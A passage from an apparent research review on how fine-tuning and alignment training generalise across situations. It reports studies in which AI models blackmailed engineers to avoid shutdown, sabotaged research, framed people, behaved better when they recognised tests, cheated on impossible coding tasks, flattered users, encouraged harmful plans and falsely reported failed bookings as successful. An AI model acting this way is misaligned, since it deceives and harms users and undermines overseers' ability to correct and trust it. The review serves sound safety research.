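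Such effects can depend on seemingly unimportant details. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports the results of applying the same insecure-code fine-tuning to versions of a model from different points in pretraining. Some versions became more misaligned and others became slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly as pretraining went on. The researchers suspect that the internal features behind the generalisation can suddenly break or recover. The outcome can also vary between runs that start from the same model, as it did for the three models that became misaligned in only one of Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs.

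The effects can also be easy to undo. OpenAI's researchers reversed emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on a small amount of benign data, even when the data was unrelated to alignment.

Emergent misalignment carries over to situations unlike the training data, so it is fragile rather than brittle: training may not produce the tendency, and the tendency may not survive further training. A developer who fine-tunes a model once and finds no harm therefore has only weak evidence that the same data will be harmless with the next version of the model.

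### Economics answers and political views

The examples so far were wrong or strange enough for a careful developer to notice. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used answers that a business might well choose. They wrote 200 economics questions and had a language model answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced perspective. The answers were dry and defensible, mentioned no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers for four passes.

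The right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning answers moved it to the left. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shifts on other subjects were 0.19 and 0.17. Even the balanced answers moved the model somewhat to the right. On an outside test of political opinions, the models moved in the expected directions but only slightly. In a replication with Gemma-3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, the shifts were smaller, at 0.04 and 0.09.

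Small, practical datasets had nearly as much effect. Fifty answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human-resources consultant, moved GPT-4.1 90% as far to the left as the left-leaning economics answers had.

To see how much of this came from training, Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt instead. On economics, this moved the answers almost as far as fine-tuning had. On other subjects, fine-tuning moved them further, and prompting with the right-leaning examples had little effect on most subjects. Heavy training seems to strengthen associations that are only implicit in the examples. But fine-tuning used 200 examples and the prompt contained only five, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of more data.

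Changing only the tone of the training data can also change a model's behavior. In another test, the researchers rewrote accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine, keeping the content the same. A model trained on the rewritten answers pushed back less against users' dangerous delusions, and its score fell from 0.74 to 0.58. When a user was distressed about a new phone mast, it offered sympathy, whereas the original model had corrected the user's mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues found a very similar effect when they trained models to be warm.

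The researchers also report that this model became more credulous about subjects from gardening to architecture. That evidence is weaker, because the model's credulity score also rose by 0.27 on control questions, where it should not have changed. Some of the increase may reflect a general change of style that the AI judge scored as credulity.

### Good advice in the wrong context

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 acceptable answers from one context and tested them in another where the same behaviour would be wrong. For example, a farmer may have good reason to choose animals by sex, but an employer should not choose staff that way.

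| Training examples | Test questions | Misaligned before training | Misaligned after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping or sharing research data | Users' private data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Risks taken by animals or soldiers | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

Unlike in emergent misalignment, the damage stayed mostly local. On the eight questions from the original insecure-code study, no model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time. The internal directions behind the three kinds of failure were also nearly unrelated, so the failures did not come from a single tendency towards bad behaviour. A developer who ran only general safety tests would probably have missed all three.

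The researchers wrote each test question to resemble a training question and then made it more challenging, so these rates do not estimate what ordinary users would see. Rewording the privacy questions lowered the misalignment rate but left it well above the original level.

Adding up to 4,000 examples of generally safe behaviour, four times the size of the training set, did not reliably fix the privacy problem, but adding 50 examples of correct behaviour with private data brought the misalignment rate back to its level before training. The 50 examples showed that the right thing to do with research data is not always the right thing to do with personal data. They made up less than 5% of the mixture and needed no extra weight.

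The difficulty is knowing which 50 examples to write. Bakman and colleagues knew where the failure was because they had designed it, and they acknowledge that finding vulnerable contexts in advance may be hard. The shop would likewise need to realise that training on chats about parcels could affect answers about guarantees.

### Predicting how far effects will spread

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) finds that fine-tuned models tend to give more misaligned answers to prompts that the original model represents as similar to the training prompts. The paper measures the distance between a test prompt and the average training prompt in the original model's internal activity. Across 12 combinations of model and data, this distance had an average rank correlation of −0.73 with misalignment after training. Context confusion seems to work in a similar way. The original models represented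 Bakman and colleagues' test questions as almost as similar to the training questions as the training questions were to one another. When the researchers reduced this similarity during training, misalignment fell in most cases.

Two inputs can be similar without producing similar internal activity in the model, and vice versa. In Awasthi and colleagues' simple models, the overlap in how inputs affected the parameters predicted spread, while the distance between inputs did not.

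Zhang and colleagues used only the model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning to predict its alignment score on that question afterwards. Their predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. That is useful for deciding which questions to test first, but it leaves at least half of the variation unexplained.

Mukherjee and colleagues' line instead uses the rate of a behaviour in the training domain to predict its rate elsewhere. They fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. In the median case, it explained 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy. There were exceptions, such as one model whose slope from extreme sports advice to medical advice was 0.16, while the others' ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. The method also requires measurements from other models on the same two subjects, so a developer can't use it to predict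 behaviour on a subject that nobody has tested.

Putting a few training examples in the prompt takes fewer resources than any of these methods. Graham and colleagues found that this usually showed the direction in which fine-tuning would move the model, but it could miss large shifts. In the best-known case, prompting with insecure-code examples did not reveal the broad misalignment that training on them can cause.

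### How closely this resembles ordinary post-training

Developers of general assistants train on a wide mixture of tasks, whereas most of these experiments used only one kind of example. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) presents evidence that this narrowness matters. The researchers recorded models' internal activity on the first few words of unrelated web text, before and after narrow fine-tuning. The difference alone often revealed the subject of the training. When they added a magnified version of this difference to the internal activity of a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks.

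The researchers suspect a form of overfitting, in which the model learns to represent the training topic constantly because every example shares it. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, but sometimes made the model worse at learning the intended material. They warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training.

The objection is a good reason not to apply the rates in these studies to general assistants. It has less force for businesses that fine-tune on a few hundred examples of one task, because the experiments are fairly realistic for them. Mixing in other data also doesn't always solve the problem. When Graham and colleagues added an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the model trained on left-leaning economics kept about half of its shift and was still significantly to the left on all ten political and social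 subjects they tested. The right-leaning model was still significantly shifted on only two. Together with the privacy experiment, this suggests that a wider mixture helps most when it includes situations where the narrow lesson would be wrong. Training designed to teach good values is different because its examples can include such situations on purpose.

Almost all of these experiments used example answers written by language models, and none trained on human comparisons. The closest to human feedback is a test by Zhang and colleagues, who trained on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted answers also caused some, changing the model's behavior outside chemistry even though people had approved of each answer.

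## Alignment training tested outside the situations it used

Developers also fine-tune models on purpose to be honest, cautious or fair. They can't include every situation the model will meet in the training, so they have to find out whether the values carry over to the situations they left out.

### When a model acquires its stances

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked how models' opinions changed during fine-tuning. They asked four models (3 to 8 billion parameters) 550 questions on 11 disputed topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

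Supervised fine-tuning had a large and rapid effect. A small Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an early ChatGPT model, became 38 percentage points more likely to give neutral answers about immigration, and its share of neutral answers was close to its peak after 9% of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, gave hardly any more neutral answers but became 15 points more likely to give supportive ones. Each shift matched the most common stance in the training data. On the topics tested, 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive, although both datasets are mainly meant to teach models to follow instructions.

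Further training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF usually changed these stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected responses in these datasets mostly take similar stances and differ in length, tone or style. To widen the difference in stance, which they call the value gap, they had a language model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and always marked the same side as preferred. They trained models with DPO, ordinary reinforcement learning, and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use the starting model's probabilities.

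| Comparisons used | Reinforcement learning | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | +11 points | +2 points | +18 points |
| Wide value gap, supportive answers preferred | 0 points | +53 points | +15 points |

The figures are changes in the probability of a supportive answer about immigration. The two rows may start from different models, but the wide gap clearly made a large difference with DPO and little or none with the other methods. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards them. Reinforcement learning barely moved it in either direction, probably because of the KL penalty, since a weaker penalty allowed more change. A clear contrast in the data therefore has little effect if the update is too small.

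The claim that common preference data changes little is also somewhat too strong. On climate change, SimPO with UltraFeedback made answers 27 points more supportive, compared with 15 points from Alpaca. The training data also covered the topics in the test questions, so the study examines where stances come from but doesn't test whether they are robust.

### Claude's failures with tools

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic did when its Claude 4 models failed in situations their safety training had not covered. In fictional tests, a model learned that engineers were about to shut it down and had the chance to blackmail one of them, which Claude 4 models sometimes did. Nearly all of their safety training had consisted of chats in which the model only wrote replies, but in these tests it used tools and acted by itself.

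The researchers began with training data that closely resembled the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, such as sabotaging a rival system. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not use the unethical method and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

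That is a small effect for 10,000 distinguishing cases. One possible reason is that the transcripts were close to what the model already wrote. If it had also misbehaved in 22% of the training scenarios, removing the transcripts that showed misbehavior would make each remaining response only 1.28 times as likely as before, a KL divergence of 0.25 nats. A model that learned this perfectly would never misbehave in those scenarios, but each example pushes it only weakly in that direction.

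The researchers next changed the responses. They had Claude write them with a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) that told it to think carefully about honesty, rules and human authority, then removed this instruction before training. Claude refused to misbehave with or without the instruction, but its reasoning differed. In one transcript written without it, a ship-repair assistant analysed its goals at length and dismissed sabotage in two sentences. In one written with it, an assistant explained that changing performance data would be falsification and planned to object openly to the unfair way its work was judged.

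Training on the responses from the best instruction cut misbehaviour to about 3%. The researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset, so dataset size doesn't explain the reduction.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

The most efficient dataset looked much less like the tests. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the AI for advice. For example, a security engineer at a power company asks whether to raise the share of the network that automatic defences can affect without human approval from 10% to 20% or 25%. A similar automatic response once cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers are now exploiting the delay that approval causes. Claude declines to choose a number, asks what went wrong in the earlier incident, and suggests allowing automatic action only where it is easy to reverse.

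| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, bait refused | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Test-like scenarios with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice dataset worked as well as the largest test-like dataset with one twenty-eighth of the text. Training on it also gave better results on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such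 scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

The advice data only partly support Kutasov and colleagues' conclusion that reasons matter more than actions. Claude drafted each response, then rewrote it to agree better with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without the rewrite, misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. So advice on dilemmas did not help much by itself, and the benefit depended on the quality of the responses. But a rewrite can change the recommendation, the tone and the level of detail as well as the reasons. The robot-arm experiments with ReCouPLe isolated the effect of reasons more cleanly, though in a far simpler setting.

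The advice was also closer to the tests than it appears. Its format was new, but the researchers already knew which value had failed when they generated it. They told Claude that the model was willing to take extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for relevant principles from the constitution.

### Tools that nobody needed

Another experiment changed only the setting of the training tasks and left the users' messages as they were. Anthropic's reinforcement learning tasks for harmlessness covered many topics, but in most of them a user made a harmful request and the system prompt was short or absent. The researchers added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts to some of these tasks. The tools were never useful, and the model still only had to answer a person, but it improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests than a model trained on the unmodified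 tasks.

The post calls this effect substantial in its introduction and small but significant in its results section. The tools and the system prompts changed together, so either could have caused it. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum essay without experiments of its own, distinguishes between widening the kinds of decision in the training data and widening the contexts in which those decisions arise. For a network that recognises forks, the first would mean showing it forks with two or six tines, and the second would mean showing it ordinary forks in new lighting. Adding unused tools widened the contexts. A model might have learned to refuse harmful requests only when no tools were present, but that rule would have failed on the extra tasks.

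### Falling back on pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude 4's behaviour. The safety training might have rewarded the behaviour by mistake, or the behaviour might have spread from other training, such as training on coding. They favour the third explanation, that the safety data did not cover situations like these and the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. It would then continue the scenario as a dramatic story in which an AI behaves as AIs often do in science fiction.

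Their evidence fits this account but doesn't settle it. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a sabotage scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had attached good behaviour to the character called Claude. But it still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was named Claude.

The researchers also tried to change what the model would fall back on. They trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that act in line with the constitution, and then on ordinary chat transcripts. Misbehaviour fell significantly, although the stories were not written to address blackmail or the other tests. A much larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These results fit the fallback account, but they also fit the simpler idea that any examples of well-behaved AIs help. The researchers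 are unsure which features of the stories matter.

Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller model. Misbehaviour fell even in the version that had not been trained on stories or constitutional documents, and the versions trained on them kept their advantage. This is good evidence that harmlessness training did not cause the problem, but much weaker evidence about training on coding and other skills, because these runs used only harmlessness tasks.

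### OpenAI's negative result

A stricter test of the account would leave out safety training, so that little else would guide the model's behavior. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) comes close to this. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents, or about 340 million tokens, in which AIs chose well. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents in which AIs chose badly, and a third copy skipped midtraining. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

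On multiple-choice questions like the scenarios in the documents, the three models ranked as expected, although the differences were smaller than in the study by Tice and colleagues that inspired the experiment. On more realistic chat tests, the model trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model that had seen neither. On tests of agents, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

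If models fell back on earlier training wherever safety data was missing, 340 million tokens of good or bad examples should have mattered more than this. The results agree with Anthropic on one point, the blackmail test, where the model trained on good documents behaved better than the one trained on bad documents. Models may fall back on earlier training in scenarios that read like stories but not in ordinary work. OpenAI suggests that good and bad documents alike may make alignment more prominent to the model, which would explain why bad examples sometimes helped. It also cautions that it tried only one kind of document and that a larger amount might have worked.

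The documents included the AIs' reasons for their choices, so reasons alone do not guarantee transfer. The model may also have needed later training that connected the documents to its own behaviour.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents about different values. One copy's documents attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on those cheese preferences. The first copy came to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Like the shop's 200 comparisons, the cheese data fitted both values equally well, and the earlier documents determined which one the model learned.

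Li and colleagues then trained models on documents explaining why an AI should accept being replaced, and fine-tuned them on simple conversations. In tests where an agent could harm people or its company to avoid replacement, this cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, left misbehaviour at 48% and 14% respectively. Training on the documents alone also left it much higher than the combination did.

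They also compared a set of five bare rules with versions that added either explanations or more detailed rules. Both additions improved behaviour in the tests, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify harm. In the first Qwen model, the rate of this failure was 20% with bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations. As with the advice data, the researchers wrote the documents with this kind of failure in mind. The advantage over fine-tuning with written reasoning also disappeared in the second Qwen model when it had enough fine-tuning data.

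### Rewarding beneficial traits

OpenAI had more success with reinforcement learning. For *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) created conversations to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, in 12 domains that included health, law and engineering. Each conversation put some pressure on the trait and had criteria for a good answer. In one, a warehouse manager has 50 minutes to make the lights on 620 robots look brighter for an important visitor. A good answer avoids a risky update to the whole fleet.

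These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an ordinary reinforcement learning run, and a baseline model had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. The researchers compared the two models on 53 other tests of safety, honesty and health. The new model did better on 44 of them, and the improvement was significant on 30. It did significantly worse on three. On average, it scored 9.1 percentage points higher.

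They then varied the 5%.

| Conversations | What the reward favoured | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 domains | Beneficial traits | Better on 44 of 53 tests |
| Health only | Beneficial traits | Better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health |
| No health or science | Beneficial traits | Better on health and mental-health tests |
| All 12 domains | General helpfulness | No significant gain on any of 10 tests |

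The most striking result came from the model trained only on health conversations. One test uses impossible programming problems, which a model can pass only by cheating. The health-trained model avoided cheating 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the baseline. As in emergent misalignment, training on a narrow range of subjects affected behaviour in a very different one, but here the behaviour improved.

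The last row of the table keeps the breadth of the prompts the same and changes only what the judgements reward. Covering 12 domains did not measurably improve honesty or safety when the judgements rewarded general helpfulness.

The trained model refused more often than the baseline, declining 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests compared with 13.2%, and 2.7% compared with 1.5% in everyday conversations. Refusals explain only part of the improvement, because the trained model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only questions that both models had answered. They also acknowledge that some tests may share a deeper feature with the training. A model that learns to admit that it invented a medical citation may be learning the same honesty that a test of deception measures. That would make the tests less independent of the training, but a robust value should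 carry over between situations in this way.

### Safety after further training

A value that holds in new situations may still not survive later training. To test this, Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their model on bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a comparison model's fell by 0.36. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the extra resistance could have come from any long run of such training.

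Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied a more ordinary threat, later training to be helpful. The experiments used 144 tasks with simulated tools. In one, a user asks an agent to give a patient "a larger dosage" of a diabetes drug without naming the dose. Before safety training with DPO, a Qwen model guessed 1,500 mg and updated the record. Afterward, it asked for the dose.

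Plaut trained four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. Some had safety training (S), some had helpfulness training (H), and some had one followed by the other. The measure of how much safety survived was

persistence = [safety(S then H) − safety(H only)] / [safety(S only) − safety(H only)]

Suppose the safety score, which runs from 0 to 3, is 2.5 after safety training alone and 1.5 after helpfulness training alone. A model that scores 2.34 after safety training followed by helpfulness training has a persistence of 84%, because it keeps 84% of the difference between those two scores. The average persistence was 84%, and it ranged from 64% to 105% across individual models and settings. When helpfulness training came first, almost none of the gain in helpfulness remained after safety training.

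The way Plaut selected comparisons may explain this asymmetry. A pair entered the data only if its scores differed by at least two points. Asking the user for missing details typically scores 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, while going ahead unsafely scores 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. Such a pair enters the safety data but not the helpfulness data, because its helpfulness scores differ by only one point. The helpfulness data would therefore have contained few pairs that discouraged the habit of asking. Data that rewarded immediate action over asking might have undone much more of that habit.

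The study also used only one benchmark and one training method, and Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. The result is still evidence that a safe habit can survive later training that doesn't directly oppose it.

### What the successful datasets had in common

Training did not reliably transfer better to new situations when it used more data or covered more subjects. Three million tokens of advice worked better outside the tests than 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and 340 million tokens of stories and articles about AIs had little effect on realistic tasks. Health conversations alone improved behaviour in programming, while conversations from all 12 domains had no such effect when training rewarded helpfulness.

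In the clearest successes, training favoured one response over another because of the value being taught. Training on the trait conversations rewarded honesty or caution where another response would have been easier. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, DPO changed models' stances greatly only when the preferred and rejected answers took opposite sides.

Such a contrast is apparently not enough by itself, because the 10,000 transcripts of refused bait also had one. The responses that worked much better also differed from what the model would have written anyway, and they related the decision to broader principles. A model can apply a principle such as "don't use private information to coerce people" to a new case more easily than the memory of one refusal. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment here varied the reasons while keeping the decisions, length and style the same.

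The starting model may matter as much as the data. All the small datasets whose effects transferred to new situations were used to fine-tune capable language models that had already learned a great deal about ethics from human writing. If the training mostly strengthened existing tendencies, the same data could fail to produce that transfer in a model with different tendencies.

Language models wrote the advice, the documents and the trait conversations in these experiments, usually from principles that people had chosen. None of the experiments relied mainly on new human judgements. The models' judgements may be more consistent than those of human labellers, so a few hundred human judgements might not work as well.

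### Developers testing their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI ran the largest of these studies on their own models, often with their own tests and with training data that outsiders cannot inspect. They have published unfavourable results, including OpenAI's on midtraining, and many of the tests of beneficial traits came from other researchers. But a developer that knows which failure it wants to fix can keep revising the training data until the test score improves.

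Models may also recognise the tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discusses Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, partly because it could tell it was being tested. When researchers partly suppressed this awareness by altering the model's internal activity, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Sonnet 4.5 was one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling its blackmail tests.

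OpenAI partly addressed this problem by using real conversations for 16 of its 53 tests. The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 14 of them, but its average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all the tests. The improvement therefore extends to realistic prompts but appears smaller there.

Independent tests can reveal gaps that developers missed. All four models that Plaut trained had already received safety training from their developers, but all four did poorly on safety when they had to use tools.

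Short training runs can fix known alignment failures in situations beyond the tests used to develop them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten problems that researchers already knew how to measure, including deception and sycophancy. Each run took about 30 minutes on one chip. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

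Anthropic's own researchers still doubt that alignment training generally works outside the situations it used. In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an expert's assessment rather than the result of a controlled experiment, but it draws on investigations of real incidents, including some in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorized actions.

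## User ratings as a training signal in a deployed chatbot

Once a chatbot is in use, its developer can also train it on users' ratings. Users provide these ratings for free, in large numbers, and on the prompts the model actually receives. But a thumbs-up records only that someone liked an answer at the time, so this feedback can be narrow in what it measures even when it covers many situations.

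In April 2025, OpenAI added user ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company withdrew the new version within days because it was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right.

### The April update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. After supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec (OpenAI's guide to how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. Researchers often test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them in one model.

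The April update changed memory, the freshness of the data and the use of feedback. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The new model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. This gap resembles the lack of tool use in Claude 4's safety training. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. This made it a poor check on a model just trained to earn thumbs-up ratings.

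Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI maintains that they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a different account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to three of them, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI released the model anyway because users in the trial had liked it.

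OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and let volunteers try some models before release. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if user trials went well. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. Measuring long-term satisfaction might help when users later notice the consequences of bad advice, but it would help less if they go on enjoying flattery. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users in the trial were more likely to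 come back daily to the sycophantic version.

### An invented example

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a weak business plan. The numbers here are invented. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w* and the primary signal has the rest, the total rewards are

candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.3w = 0.8 − 0.5w

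flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The two are equal when *w* is one third. Training favours the candid reply below that weight and the flattering one above it. The table shows how often the ideal trained model would flatter if these were the only possible replies and the starting model gave them equally often.

| Weight on ratings | Reward for candid reply | Reward for flattering reply | Flattering replies if β = 0.1 | Flattering replies if β = 0.01 |
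|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 23% | under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 43% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 65% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 82% | over 99.9% |

The weight determines which reply the model favors, and β, which limits the size of the update, determines how strongly. With a small β, raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.4 turns a model that rarely flatters into one that nearly always does. A million more ratings would not change the threshold, because they would only make the estimates of 0.3 and 0.9 more precise.

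Changes that are harmless separately can also cross the threshold when combined. Suppose the weight starts at 0.2 and the flattering reply's primary score starts at 0.5. If some other change raises that score to 0.6, the candid reply still wins by 0.04. If the developer only raises the weight to 0.3, the candid reply wins by 0.03. If the developer makes both changes, the flattering reply wins by 0.04. OpenAI's account fits this pattern, since each change had looked beneficial by itself.

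### What caused the sycophancy

The ratings and the sycophancy both came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so the incident is not a clear case of a value failing in unfamiliar situations. The model may have learned what the ratings rewarded and applied it widely. More varied prompts would not have prevented this unless the people rating the responses had distinguished good advice from pleasing advice.

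The incident is weaker evidence about weight. OpenAI published neither the weights of its training signals nor a comparison with a model trained without the new signal, and it called its explanation an "early assessment". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from inside the company, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But there were other possible causes. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes an OpenAI model designer who wrote that the system message launched with the update had "unintended behavior effects".

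The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. The signal added in April therefore can't explain all of GPT-4o's sycophancy, although earlier user feedback may have contributed. In *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) describe training on head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. People who worked on the training told them that early versions trained heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

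### Changing only the weight

Meta ran the kind of comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on one user signal, a heart emoji that people could add to a reply from Meta's chatbot. One reward model learned to predict hearts, while two others scored helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

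| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell in both versions trained for hearts. The replies became more cheerful and contained about half as many follow-up questions. Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Over-optimisation for hearts led the version with the highest weight to say goodbye for no reason at times, and to answer one user's gibberish with a series of farewells.

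The reward model was nevertheless a good predictor of hearts. Across ten earlier models that had not been trained directly for hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals.

Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages, mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. To train the reward model, the researchers raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%, which gave each heart about 111 times its natural weight relative to the other examples. In principle, this reweighting does not change which reply scores higher, because it multiplies the predicted odds of a heart by the same amount for every reply. The weight given to the finished reward model can change which reply is favored overall, because it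 sets the balance between hearts and other goals.

The experiment is good evidence that giving user approval more weight can make a model less helpful, at least as scored by another reward model. It did not measure sycophancy directly. The increase in hearts at the lower weight is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings from simulated users played by other language models. Researchers can't ethically train a chatbot on vulnerable people to see whether it learns to harm them. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave high ratings for encouragement. In another, a booking tool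 failed, and users tended to give low ratings if the chatbot admitted it.

The original model had received safety training and behaved well in almost all these conversations. Within a few rounds of further training, it began encouraging harmful plans and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% were gameable, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and the others appropriate advice. It could distinguish the two groups by using notes about their character, but the effect did not depend on the notes calling gameable users gullible. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, this model scored about the same as before training.

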